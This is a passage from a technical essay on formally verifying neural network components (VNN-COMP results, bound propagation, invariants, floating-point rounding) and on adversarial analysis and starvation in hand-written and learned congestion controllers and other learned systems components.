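The last line is necessary because a network's inputs can take values in between. At a = 0.5, for example, the left side is 0.5, so the test fails. With these pieces, anyone can turn a logical formula into a network that breaks its requirement only if some combination of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that settles the requirement has then solved the logical puzzle too. (The last test is a correction. An earlier proof used a condition that every number between 0 and 1 meets.)

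Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but nobody knows a comparably short way to check a proof that no counterexamples exist.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, and a network that encodes a logical puzzle is hard to verify by design. How hard it is to verify an ordinary trained controller remains an empirical question.

### How verifiers skip most of the cases

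Interval bounds fail on the two-neuron example because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation keeps this dependence. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement without any split.

Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU, so the verifier can use any such line as a lower bound. Suppose the goal is to prove that y is never negative. A slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes step by step to tighten its bounds, much as training adjusts weights.

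Linear bounds also settle the row that interval bounds left undecided for the toy controller at the start. When both delays are at least 0.5, neither neuron's sum is ever negative, so each ReLU simply passes its sum on:

output = (d₁ + d₂ − 1) − (2d₁ + d₂ − 1) + 0.25 = 0.25 − d₁

Because d₁ is at least 0.5, the output is at most −0.25, so the window always shrinks. Neurons that stay in one case over the whole range are called stable. They need no splitting, so only unstable neurons count towards 2ⁿ.

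If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the range of an input, or splits an unstable neuron into its two cases, and computes new bounds for each part. It drops the parts that meet the requirement and splits the rest again, until nothing is left or it finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN uses each split to tighten its linear bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away regions that cannot contain a violation. In proofs about the stability of neural controllers, it could reduce both the size of the problem and the running time by over half. Marabou, the verifier inside whiRL, searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. It solves the linear constraints first and delays splitting neurons as long as it can.

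None of these steps requires anyone to know what a neuron is for. They do depend on how the network is built, as a benchmark called Relusplitter shows. It takes a network and generates another that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. One way to achieve this would be to use the identity

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

In the rewritten network, a quantity z that needed no splitting now passes through two neurons that may both need splitting. Ladner and colleagues report results on 120 problems, which include original and rewritten networks. The two best verifiers settled all 120, while SuperSimple, which propagates linear bounds but never splits, settled 52. A person understands the original and rewritten networks equally well, so the added difficulty has nothing to do with understanding. Size can similarly affect difficulty, as Zangooei and colleagues found with the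 smaller version of Pensieve.

### What verifiers manage now

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182, and gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark that hides counterexamples on purpose. The results varied a great deal between kinds of network:

| Networks | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
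|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database and video components | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| Image classifiers, mostly chosen for difficulty | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 |

The first row is the most relevant to performance-critical software. Its networks find records in a database, estimate how many rows a query will return, or choose the bitrate of streamed video. The requirements are that the prediction error stay within a limit or that a larger input never produce a smaller output. The largest of these networks has about 37 million weights and constants, hundreds of times as many as Orca, so size alone evidently doesn't prevent a proof, at least for requirements of this kind.

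This perfect score is a little less impressive than it looks, because the α,β-CROWN team and outside collaborators proposed the benchmark and simplified some of the systems in it. For example, a learned database index normally consists of several networks, and the first network's output determines which one is used next. Verifiers handled this switch badly, so the team trained one larger network instead. Teams may also tune their tools to the benchmarks, and an engineer with a new controller would have to do that tuning alone. SuperSimple, which needs little expertise, settled 26 of the same 194 problems.

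A verdict of "proved" is also only as trustworthy as the verifier. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have found a better method, but the benchmark's designers warn that their benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. They had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and the competition penalises a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

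Such proofs would matter even more for verifiers that people haven't written by hand. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent, and it came second overall, settling 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Checkable proofs would let an engineer rely on its verdicts without studying its code.

### What an author's invariants contribute

Verifying hand-written code is often undecidable, as Kazak and colleagues noted, but people can supply what an automatic procedure fails to find. Consider a simplified controller:

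```
window = 10
repeat forever:
    if a packet was lost:
        window = max(2, 0.7 * window)
    else:
        window = min(1000, window + 1)
```

The window must never exceed 1,000. A tool that follows every path must check up to 2^t paths after t rounds, and the loop never ends. An invariant avoids this by reducing the proof to two cases. If the window is between 2 and 1,000 before a round, it is between 2 and 700 after a loss and between 3 and 1,000 otherwise. Both ranges lie between 2 and 1,000, and the window starts at 10, so it always stays within those bounds.

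Finding this invariant took no effort, because the author wrote the limits into the code. Larger programs take much more work. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, reported in 2009 that proving about 8,700 lines of C correct had taken about 200,000 lines of proof and some 20 person-years, including work on proof tools. Much of the work went into finding and proving invariants. An early version of CompCert, a C compiler whose translation steps have a machine-checked proof, took about three person-years.

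The effort put into these projects produced strong guarantees. Csmith's developers, who test compilers with randomly generated programs, reported in 2011 that six processor-years of testing had found no wrong translations in the parts of CompCert covered by its proof. They did find errors in parts the proof left out, and in every other compiler they tested. The seL4 proof establishes that the C code does what a full specification of the kernel requires. Nobody has proved anything so comprehensive about a learned component. The competition's requirements are much narrower, so a two-minute proof that a component meets one of them establishes much less.

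Language models are reducing this labour, as *VeruSAGE-Bench* and *SeVerus* showed. An earlier test, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025), required models to write both the program and its proof from a formal specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, although the problem sets differed between languages.

### Putting a contract around a network

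An invariant can also describe the system around a network, which removes the need to find one inside it. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, gives a small example. A neural network steers a car along a straight road 6 units wide, in a crosswind, and the car must never leave the road. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The network takes the current reading, r, and the previous one, s, and outputs a change, a, in the car's sideways velocity.

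Their proof rests on one contract for the network:

if r and s are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then a + 2r − s is between −1.25 and 1.25

To see why this is enough, let p be the car's current position and q its previous one. The car has just moved by p − q. In the next step it will move by the same amount, plus the controller's change a, plus the change in the wind, g:

next position = 2p − q + a + g

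The sensor errors make 2p − q differ from 2r − s by at most 0.75. The car's next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the centre, so the car is still on the road. While it is on the road, both readings stay within 3.25, so the contract applies at the next step and every step after that.

Daggitt and colleagues checked the induction in Agda, a proof assistant, and used Marabou to prove that the trained network meets the contract. Marabou only had to check whether the sum could ever reach 1.25 or fall to −1.25. The complete proof covers journeys of any length, although Marabou examined the network for only a single step. A proof about an endless run therefore does not require a readable network, but someone must understand the car and the wind well enough to find the contract.

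In the example, the readable rule a = s − 2r makes the sum exactly zero, so one line of algebra proves that it meets the contract. An engineer who has found the contract has almost written the controller. A network is attractive when the contract permits many behaviours and the engineer doesn't know which one performs best.

Daggitt and colleagues do think that a network's lack of structure matters for people using proof assistants, which work best when a proof divides into meaningful parts. The largest networks anyone had verified entirely in such a tool had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers had reached millions. They also say that ordinary software is usually close to correct by the time someone tries to verify it, but a network often fails to learn the required property from data alone. In that case the property is false, and understanding the network better would not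 produce a proof.

### Treating a network as ordinary code

A network is also a program, so tools that verify ordinary software can in principle check it. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their collection of 912 tasks, each a piece of C code with a requirement and a known answer. Given 900 seconds of processor time per task, the verifiers on average gave correct answers for 11% of the tasks, wrong answers for 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

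| Code to verify | Tasks | Correct, on average | Wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Whole networks made for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Whole networks from an earlier verification competition | 331 | 0–3% | 0% |

The tools behind the averages performed very differently. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but could handle only the smallest networks. It solved 6 of 96 tasks on networks trained to imitate a curve. Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 tasks with ten errors, while the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

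The most useful comparison is in the last row of the table, which covers 296 tasks on networks trained by reinforcement learning. These networks have two layers of 64 to 256 neurons, about the size of Orca's. CBMC settled 80 of the tasks, and the other tools in the table settled none. Yet specialised verifiers had already supplied verdicts on the original versions of these problems, and Manino and colleagues used those verdicts in their answer key. The networks were equally opaque to both kinds of tool, but the specialised verifiers had methods designed for long chains of sums and ReLUs.

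This supports part of the common argument, since conventional software tools do handle neural networks badly. But they do so because of their methods and the arithmetic they have to follow. Software verifiers also had a harder task, because they reason about the rounded numbers that a computer actually uses.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most neural network verifiers treat weights and measurements as exact real numbers, but computers usually store them with limited precision and round after each operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A proof in exact arithmetic that the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the 32-bit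 version.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that ONNX, the usual file format for passing networks to verifiers, does not fix this order, and that graphics processors running many operations in parallel may change it. They cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs on which networks with robustness proofs failed because of rounding. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

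Those failures came from deliberate searches or deliberately constructed networks. Rounding seems to matter less often in ordinary problems. When Manino and colleagues translated 208 problems with known counterexamples into C, the counterexamples still worked for 206. In the 2026 competition, a verifier still earns its points if the network's output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, but the result does not refute another tool's proof.

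An engineer can also leave a margin for rounding errors. If the window must not grow, the verifier can prove that the controller's output is at most −0.001 rather than at most zero. Rounding errors in a small controller are normally far smaller than this, but a full guarantee requires proving a limit on them. Using whole numbers throughout, as Nvidia did in one version of its network, avoids errors that depend on the order of additions, but then the verifier has to handle whole-number arithmetic. Hand-written code can also differ from the formula it implements. CUBIC's growth curve contains a cube root, which Linux approximates with whole numbers, so a proof about the formula does not fully apply to the kernel.

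One way to close the gap is to define the network only once. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and verify the file, and each conversion may change what the network computes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for building, running and verifying a network inside Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The system represents the network as a graph of basic operations, so a proof can refer to the same graph that the computer runs. It can interpret this graph with exact numbers for mathematical proofs, 32-bit numbers for running the network, or intervals for computing bounds.

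TorchLean can leave the search for a proof to a fast outside verifier, which produces a certificate that Lean checks against the graph. The engineer then has to trust the checker but not the verifier. Marabou can produce certificates too, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic and that a more precise version runs more slowly. TorchLean's developers say that the routines that run on graphics processors remain unverified. This may not matter much for a controller small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

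### How to separate opacity from other causes

Existing comparisons involve components that differ in several ways at once. Orca is less readable than CUBIC, but it is also larger and does a different job in the sender. In a better experiment, researchers would take a readable controller made of straight-line pieces and translate it exactly into a ReLU network. They could then make a second network that computes the same function with the same number of unstable neurons, but with its parts mixed together so that nobody could recognise the original rule.

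The researchers would give both networks to the same verifiers, with the same requirements and time limits. If opacity prevents automatic proofs, the verifiers should leave more questions undecided for the scrambled version. The methods described above give little reason to expect a large difference if the bounds start equally tight, which they would have to check.

In the second half of the experiment, two groups of engineers would receive the same model of a link and try to prove a requirement for connections of any length. One group would have the readable rule and the other the scrambled network, and both could use verifiers and language models. The difference in the hours they needed to find a working invariant or contract would measure how much readability helps. If the group with the network took much longer, that would mean opacity makes proofs harder by hiding the idea behind the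 controller, even though a verifier could check each individual decision equally well in both cases.

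## Do hand-written controllers handle unforeseen conditions better?

An engineer can read a hand-written controller's code and see how it will respond to a given series of acknowledgements, but not which acknowledgements a real path will return. Researchers may therefore understand the worst cases of these controllers less well than is commonly assumed when they are contrasted with unpredictable neural networks. Arun (2023), in *Verifying the Performance of Network Control Algorithms*, observes that hand-written controllers often fit into tens of lines of pseudocode, yet researchers still find practical faults in the most widely used ones after decades of refinement.

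### Treating the network as an adversary

Real network paths delay packets for many reasons besides congestion. Wi-Fi devices collect packets and send them in bursts, receivers hold back acknowledgements, and operating systems make packets wait for processor time. Nobody knows how likely each combination of these delays is, so CCAC, a 2021 verification tool that Arun describes, lets an adversary choose any network behaviour within stated limits instead of using probabilities.

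In the simplest version of the model, packets wait in a queue that drains at a constant rate C, then spend a fixed time R on the rest of the round trip. They also pass through a box that can delay each packet by up to D seconds, in any pattern, without changing their order. A controller that works whatever the box does will work on every real path the box can imitate. Arun suggests setting D to one round trip, because a sender cannot react to anything faster. CCAC's full model adds queues of limited size. The limits on the box are essential because no controller could succeed if the box could also vary C at will.

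A CCAC user writes the controller and a suspected failure as logical formulas, for example "the sender uses less than 10% of the link". As in whiRL's checks of Aurora, a solver then either finds a scenario in which the failure occurs or proves that none exists within the period examined, typically 10 or 20 time steps. CCAC's network model allows some behaviour that real networks may not show, so a person must check whether each scenario is realistic.

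Unlike whiRL's formulas for Aurora, CCAC's include how the queue grows when the sender speeds up, so it can check requirements about throughput.

### Failures in readable code

Arun examined three hand-written controllers with CCAC and found serious failures in all of them. One of the three, BBR, estimates capacity from the rate at which acknowledgements arrive. Every eight round trips, it sends 25% faster for one round trip to test whether more capacity is free. If the path keeps delivering packets smoothly at BBR's current rate even during this short probe, BBR keeps its low estimate, and almost the entire link can stay idle. A mobile base station that is slow to allocate capacity could cause this.

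When the sender paced packets at twice the rate BBR prescribes, CCAC no longer found underuse on links with unlimited queues. Arun leaves proving this for connections of any length to future work. *"Solving" Congestion Control*, an overview of the research, reports that Meta uses the doubled pacing rate for most of its user-facing traffic.

The second controller was AIMD, the classic rule that adds one packet to the window every round trip and halves the window after a loss. Simple models predict that AIMD fills any link whose queue holds at least as much data as the path. CCAC found a counterexample. Take the example link from earlier, with 10,000 packets a second and a 50-millisecond round trip, and give it a queue of 1,000 packets and up to 50 milliseconds of extra delay:

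1. The extra delay lets the window reach 2,000 packets before the queue overflows. The sender detects one loss, halves its window to 1,000 and sends nothing while the path delivers the next 1,000 packets.
2. The path pauses, then drops 500 packets and delivers the remaining 500 in a burst. The sender treats these losses as part of the first event, as the standard prescribes, and doesn't halve its window again.
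3. With nothing left in flight, the sender releases 1,000 packets at once. This burst overflows the queue, and the window falls to 500.

If the extra delay then lengthens each round trip to 100 milliseconds, a window of 500 uses only half the link. An Internet standard recommends a safeguard against such bursts, but the safeguard does not prevent this sequence.

Arun then used CCAC to work out when AIMD can lose packets too early. If the queue holds no more than C × (R + D), losses can start as soon as the window is about as large as the queue. On the example link, they can start at a window of about 1,000 packets, compared with 1,500 in the simple model. Arun proved this for a range of queue sizes and delays, and conjectures that it holds generally.

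The third controller was Copa, which Arun had helped to design. It estimates congestion from the lowest round-trip time over a recent period, so that brief delays do not distort the estimate. CCAC found that two network devices in a row can still distort it. Each device regularly empties its queue, but at different moments, so packets are always waiting at one of them. Copa treats this as lasting congestion and can slow down until it uses hardly any of the link's capacity. Its designers had not thought of this case, even though they knew every line of the algorithm. When Arun changed the model to exclude such combinations, CCAC proved that Copa always uses at least half the capacity, provided the extra delay is at most one round trip and the queue is unlimited.

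### Starvation on a shared link

Many newer controllers try to keep queues short, and on a steady link they settle into a narrow range of delays. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, prove that the current methods of designing such controllers cannot always avoid starvation, an extreme form of unfairness. The version of the theorem in Arun's thesis makes four assumptions:

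- The controller is deterministic, so the same starting state and the same delays always produce the same sending rates.
- On a steady link of any capacity, it eventually uses at least a fixed fraction f of that capacity. This fraction can be as small as 1%.
- On all links above some minimum capacity, the round-trip time settles into a range no wider than δ and stays below a fixed maximum.
- The network can add more than 2δ of delay that has nothing to do with congestion, and can add different amounts for different senders.

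For any ratio s, however large, there is then a situation in which one of two senders permanently gets at least s times the throughput of the other.

The proof starts with an infinite series of links, each s/f times as fast as the one before. The delays on all these links must fit between the minimum round-trip time and the fixed maximum, so two of the links must produce almost the same delays. The controller runs alone on each of these two links, and the delays it sees are recorded. Two senders then share a link whose capacity is the sum of the two, with extra delay adjusted so that each sender sees one of the recordings. Because the controller is deterministic, each sender repeats the rates it chose when running alone, with no sign that the other sender exists.

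Vegas, an older hand-written controller, can split a link very unevenly when one sender's path has a small unrelated delay. Suppose each sender tries to keep four packets of 1,500 bytes in the queue. Four packets take 0.5 milliseconds to leave the queue at 96 megabits per second, and 0.05 milliseconds at 960. Two senders share a link of 1,056 megabits per second with 0.05 milliseconds of queueing, and the first sender's path has another 0.45 milliseconds of unrelated delay. The first sender measures 0.5 milliseconds and keeps sending at 96 megabits per second, while the second measures 0.05 and keeps sending at 960. Together they fill the link exactly, so the queue doesn't change and the 10-to-1 split persists. On a sufficiently fast link, less than half a millisecond of extra delay could produce even a 100-to-1 split.

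Arun also produced large imbalances in emulated networks with a capacity of 120 megabits per second:

| Controller | Difference between the two senders | Throughput in megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Copa | One packet of one sender had a round trip of 59 ms instead of 60 | 8.8 and 95 |
| BBR | Minimum round trips of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 and 107 |
| PCC Vivace | One sender received acknowledgements only every 60 ms | 9.9 and 99.4 |

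The theorem doesn't cover CUBIC because CUBIC keeps filling the queue until packets are lost, which causes large swings in delay. In a simulation by Arun, one CUBIC sender got 3.2 times the throughput of another, and Arun argues that such imbalances have a limit. Later experiments cast some doubt on that limit, because the imbalance between CUBIC senders grew with the link's capacity.

### Applying the same analysis to neural networks

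The theorem applies to any controller that meets its assumptions, including a learned one. The assumptions are easier to check for hand-written code. For example, a line of algebra gives Vegas's delay on a link of any capacity. Researchers can measure a neural network's delay on many links, but the theorem requires the pattern to continue on arbitrarily fast ones. Aurora trained on links of at most 6 megabits per second, and nothing guarantees that it would use even 1% of a link a thousand times faster. If it didn't, the theorem would not apply, but that would not make Aurora a better controller.

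*Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2025) queried the neural network of Astraea, a learned controller, to find the queueing delay at which it would leave its window unchanged for each of several link capacities. The results lay close to a straight line, with the rate falling from a maximum when there was no queue to zero at a certain delay. A controller that follows such a line cannot fill arbitrarily fast links, so the starvation theorem does not cover it.

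The line causes starvation at low rates instead. Suppose the rate falls along it from 100 megabits per second with no queueing delay to zero at 40 milliseconds. A rate of 1 megabit per second then corresponds to a delay of 39.6 milliseconds and a rate of 0.1 to 39.96, so a delay error of 0.36 milliseconds can change the rate tenfold. When four Astraea senders shared a 10-megabit link, the emulator's timing noise alone starved some of them. ICC, whose rate follows a logarithmic curve that also reaches zero at a fixed delay, starved a sender whose packets crossed two busy links. A different curve would avoid both problems.

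Engineers can therefore sometimes find a general explanation for a network's failure without reading its weights. It helped here that a single curve captured the relevant behaviour. The explanation is still less certain than the one for Vegas, because Astraea's curve comes from a limited number of queries, while Vegas's follows from its code.

Agarwal and colleagues also provide some evidence in favour of hand-written controllers. They ran 15 controllers from Pantheon, a public test collection, with two to eight senders on steady links of 24 to 96 megabits per second. Two hardly sent any data. Six, all hand-written, had a consistent relation between congestion and sending rate, which senders need to share a link fairly. These included BBR, CUBIC and Copa. The other seven were unfair. They included Indigo, a trained neural network; a controller generated by the search program Remy; and three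 versions of PCC, which experiments with its sending rate while running. Hand-written controllers did better as a group, but the test conditions were ordinary, and some of the unfair controllers may share fairly on a narrower range of links.

### Deriving a controller from its guarantee

Engineers can start from the guarantee they want and synthesise a controller that meets it, instead of testing a finished one. *Towards provably performant congestion control* (Agarwal, Arun and colleagues, 2024) presents CCmatic, a tool that produces controllers with proven performance in this way. It searches through possible rules and uses CCAC's methods to reject those that fail under some network behaviour.

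The search requires a choice of which measurements a rule should use. CCmatic uses the set of all paths that could have produced the sender's measurements so far. For example, if packets sent at 10 megabytes per second meet no queueing delay on a path without jitter, the link's capacity must be at least 10. If delay rises when the sender tries 15, the capacity is between 10 and 15. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if any controller can guarantee a certain level of performance, then so can one that bases its decisions only on this set.

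The resulting rules are short and readable, and their guarantees hold on paths where existing controllers struggle to guarantee even 1% utilisation. When some searches found no suitable rule, the researchers proved that none could exist. On links with short queues and variable delay, a controller that finds spare capacity quickly must risk losing more packets. The guarantees cover only a single sender with unlimited data to send.

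*FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presents the first controller with a proven limit on unfairness when delays vary. Controllers such as Vegas use delay to signal the fair sending rate, which can range over many orders of magnitude. FRCC uses it to signal the number of senders. Each sender adds 10 milliseconds of queueing delay, so a delay of 30 milliseconds means there are three senders, and each aims for a third of the link's capacity. An error of 5 milliseconds changes the count by half a sender, however fast the link is. To estimate the capacity, FRCC briefly sends extra packets. This makes the delay vary by more than the network's own jitter, so the starvation theorem does not apply.

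The proof for jittery links covers two senders with equal minimum round-trip times whose probes do not collide. It shows that one sender's throughput is at most 6.6 times the other's, or about 13 times if jitter doubles one sender's round-trip time. In tests with three senders, the shares stayed roughly equal even when one path held back acknowledgements for 128 milliseconds. However, FRCC takes tens of seconds to reach fair shares, and Agarwal and colleagues have not yet designed it to work with short queues or alongside other controllers.

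These proofs cover combinations of delays that nobody has listed or tested. They still rely on limits, such as a maximum jitter, and do not apply to a network that exceeds them.

### From training to deployment

Ordinary training provides no such guarantee, even with limits on the network. It maximises the average reward over the training conditions. A condition that never occurs in training does not affect this average, so two policies with identical training scores can behave in opposite ways under that condition. Rare conditions have little effect on the average. If one training link in a thousand is a satellite link, halving the throughput there lowers the average by only about 0.05%, assuming similar rewards on every link. Testing on new links from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the same conditions will be missing or rare.

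Engineers can guarantee performance in deployment only if they know how far deployment differs from training. If no condition is more than w times as common in deployment as in training, the average regret in deployment is at most w times the average in training. For example, if average regret is 1% in training and w = 20, it could reach 20% in deployment. If some deployment condition never occurs in training, no finite w exists, so there is no guarantee.

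People also fit hand-written rules to the conditions they test. Copa's designer recalls in *"Solving" Congestion Control* spending months adjusting it on a small set of test cases, where fixing one problem would create another. Performance became predictable only with an algorithm simple enough to analyse. But a person who thinks of a situation that no test includes can still write a rule for it.

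In *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues measured the effect of training conditions on real users. They ran Puffer, a free website that streamed live television, and randomly assigned each viewing session to an algorithm for choosing the bitrate, without telling viewers which one. Over about a year, the site streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The algorithms included a simple rule based on how much video the player had stored; Pensieve, which was trained in simulation; and Fugu, whose neural network was trained on data from Puffer itself. Fugu's network predicts how long the next chunks of video will take to arrive, and a conventional planning algorithm uses these predictions to choose the bitrate.

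The simple rule was hard to beat. Pensieve's video stalled for slightly less of the viewing time than the simple rule's (0.17% compared with 0.19%), but its picture quality was lower. Fugu did better than the simple rule on both measures, with stalls of 0.13%. A version of Fugu with the same design but trained on emulated networks did much worse with real users, which is strong evidence that the training data mattered. The data did not quickly become outdated, though, since retraining Fugu every day brought no measurable benefit.

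Puffer provides less evidence about rare failures. Only about 4% of the streams stalled, and the researchers calculated that even a year of viewing per algorithm would not be enough to reliably detect a 20% difference in stalling.

### What a fair comparison would need

Learned and hand-written controllers both fail badly in unforeseen conditions. Among the learned controllers, measurement noise cut Orca's utilisation by up to 18%, and ReGuard found scenarios in which Sage lost 64% of the achievable performance. Among the hand-written ones, CCAC found conditions that drove the performance of BBR and Copa close to zero. These figures do not show which kind is more robust. CCAC's adversary could choose any delays within its limits, and ReGuard searched only for conditions in which a hand-written controller did better than Sage, so it could not find conditions in which Sage does better than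 BBR.

Hand-written code has a clearer advantage after a failure. Arun traced BBR's low utilisation to a probe that was too weak, and changing the pacing rate removed the problem in CCAC's searches. The AIMD counterexample led to a general condition for early losses. The starvation theorem shows why better filtering of delay measurements cannot fully prevent starvation in a whole family of controllers. Astraea, a learned controller, is a partial exception, and similar analysis may work for other small neural networks.

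To compare robustness directly, researchers could run the same adversarial search against learned and hand-written controllers, with the same limits and the same measure of regret. Each controller should also serve as a baseline for the others, so that the search can reveal failures in both kinds.

Researchers could also put a small neural network into CCAC. Aurora has 48 neurons before its output, so modeling ten decisions would add 480 neurons to the formulas. The main difficulty may be the arithmetic around the network, because Aurora observes ratios and multiplies its sending rate, while CCAC's solver works best with linear formulas. Arun avoided a similar multiplication in Copa by using a lookup table. If a lookup table also worked for Aurora, researchers could use the solver to look for proofs about Aurora's throughput and compare them with proofs about AIMD or Copa on the same model.

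A randomised trial like Puffer could test congestion controllers on real traffic, provided it reported results for the worst connections as well as the average. An operator can record the rate each sender chose but usually can't see what rate the path would have allowed, a limitation the solver doesn't have.

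## Does the difficulty depend on the kind of system?

Most of the evidence so far concerns congestion control and video streaming, where nobody knows in advance which action is right. Engineers can check the output of some other learned components, for example whether a database index leads to the requested record. If correctness is easier to define and prove for these components, part of the difficulty that critics attribute to neural networks comes from the tasks engineers give them.

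*NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) collects verification problems for six learned components: a database index, a Bloom filter, a row-count estimator, a job scheduler, Aurora and Pensieve. Its requirements include the kinds that whiRL and diffRL check: limits on the output for a given set of inputs, monotonicity, and eventually taking the right action. It adds a fourth kind, which needs to hold only with a stated probability.

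The team became less confident about these requirements as the benchmark grew. In *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SysBench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2022) called the requirements of such systems "unambiguous". Two years later, Lin and colleagues described their requirements as subjective, and many of them as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". The change makes sense because the 2022 version covered only the index and the row-count estimator, whose requirements are the clearest of the six.

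### An index with a known right answer

A database index takes a key, such as an order number, and finds the position of the matching record in sorted storage. The traditional index is a B-tree, which narrows down the position through a series of comparisons. In a learned index, a neural network predicts the position and the database then searches nearby.

Let K[i] and K[i+1] be two neighbouring keys, P the true position of a key, F the network's prediction and ε the largest error allowed. He and colleagues require that for every key k from K[i] to K[i+1]:

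P(K[i]) − ε ≤ F(k) ≤ P(K[i+1]) + ε

Suppose orders 5,000 and 5,020 are neighbours at positions 300 and 301, and ε is 50. For any order number from 5,000 to 5,020, the network must predict a position between 250 and 351. The record for order 5,000 is therefore at most 51 places from the prediction, and searching that range takes at most seven comparisons. The benchmark's database has 150,000 keys, so the full requirement has 150,000 such entries.

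Keys that are in the database don't need a verifier, because an engineer can run the network on all 150,000 and record the largest error. "The Case for Learned Index Structures" describes this approach and uses B-trees wherever the network is too inaccurate. The proof matters for keys that are missing. If someone asks for all orders from 5,007 onwards when no order 5,007 exists, an unchecked network could predict a position anywhere in the database.

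Even that would only slow the lookup if the database kept widening its search until it found the right place. Ordinary code can therefore guarantee a correct answer, and ε can be chosen for speed. The proof also applies only to the database as it was when the proof was done, since inserting one record at the front moves every later record by one position.

### Row counts that must obey logic

A row-count estimator predicts how many rows a query will return, which helps the database choose an efficient way to run it. The true count is usually unknown until the query has run, but logic rules out some predictions. The count can't be negative or exceed the number of rows in the table. Adding a condition can't increase it, and widening a range can't reduce it. For example, a database can't hold fewer films from before 2020 than from before 2015. These rules hold for every database, and an engineer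 can check predictions against them without knowing any true counts.

Requirements can still be written down wrongly. In the 2022 paper's example about release years, one formula has its inequality the wrong way round. Another formula concerns rows dated between 2015 and 2020. If n rows are older than 2015 and m are older than 2020, it requires an estimate between n and m. But if n is 900 and m is 1,000, the true answer is 100, which is outside that range. The formula would be correct for a query that asks for all rows before some year between 2015 and 2020, which may be what the team meant.

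Even when the rules are exact, a network may not learn them. In tests with about 87,000 requirements, most of which concerned widening a range, He and colleagues could prove no more than half of the requirements in any group.

Accuracy is harder to specify, because how close an estimate must be to the true count depends on whether the error would lead the database to choose a slower plan.

### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

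A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It may accept an item that isn't in the set, but it must never reject one that is. A neural network can do most of this job in less memory, though it may reject some members. The learned version therefore stores those members in a small ordinary Bloom filter, which it checks whenever the network rejects an item. This ensures that no member is rejected overall, however bad the network is.

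The benchmark's items are places, given by latitude and longitude. To estimate the probability of a wrong acceptance, Lin and colleagues divide the map into 10,000 equal cells, verify each one and count the share that passes. One bad point makes a whole cell fail, so the estimate is cautious in that respect. But it weights every cell equally, and real lookups may concentrate in a few cities.

The learned scheduler decides which tasks to run next on a cluster of machines. It must not start a task that needs the output of an unfinished one. This rule is exact, and a few lines of code can enforce it by removing such tasks from the list of options. The benchmark's network already receives a list of valid tasks and gives all others a fixed score, so a proof that the network obeys the rule may mostly confirm that this filtering works.

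Another rule is that users must not get their jobs scheduled earlier by requesting more resources. This rule is hard to enforce with a simple filter, because checking it means comparing the scheduler's decision with the one it would have made for a different request.

### Clear requirements are not always the easiest to prove

The NN4SysBench website lists the results of the verifier α,β-CROWN, with ten problems for each combination of network and requirement and a limit of 180 seconds:

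| Component | Weights and constants | Requirement | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 33,000 and 66,000 | Bounded error | 57 | 0 | 3 |
| Bloom filter | 133,000 | Bounded error rates | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Row-count estimator | 103,000 and 25 million | Close to the true count | 13 | 0 | 7 |
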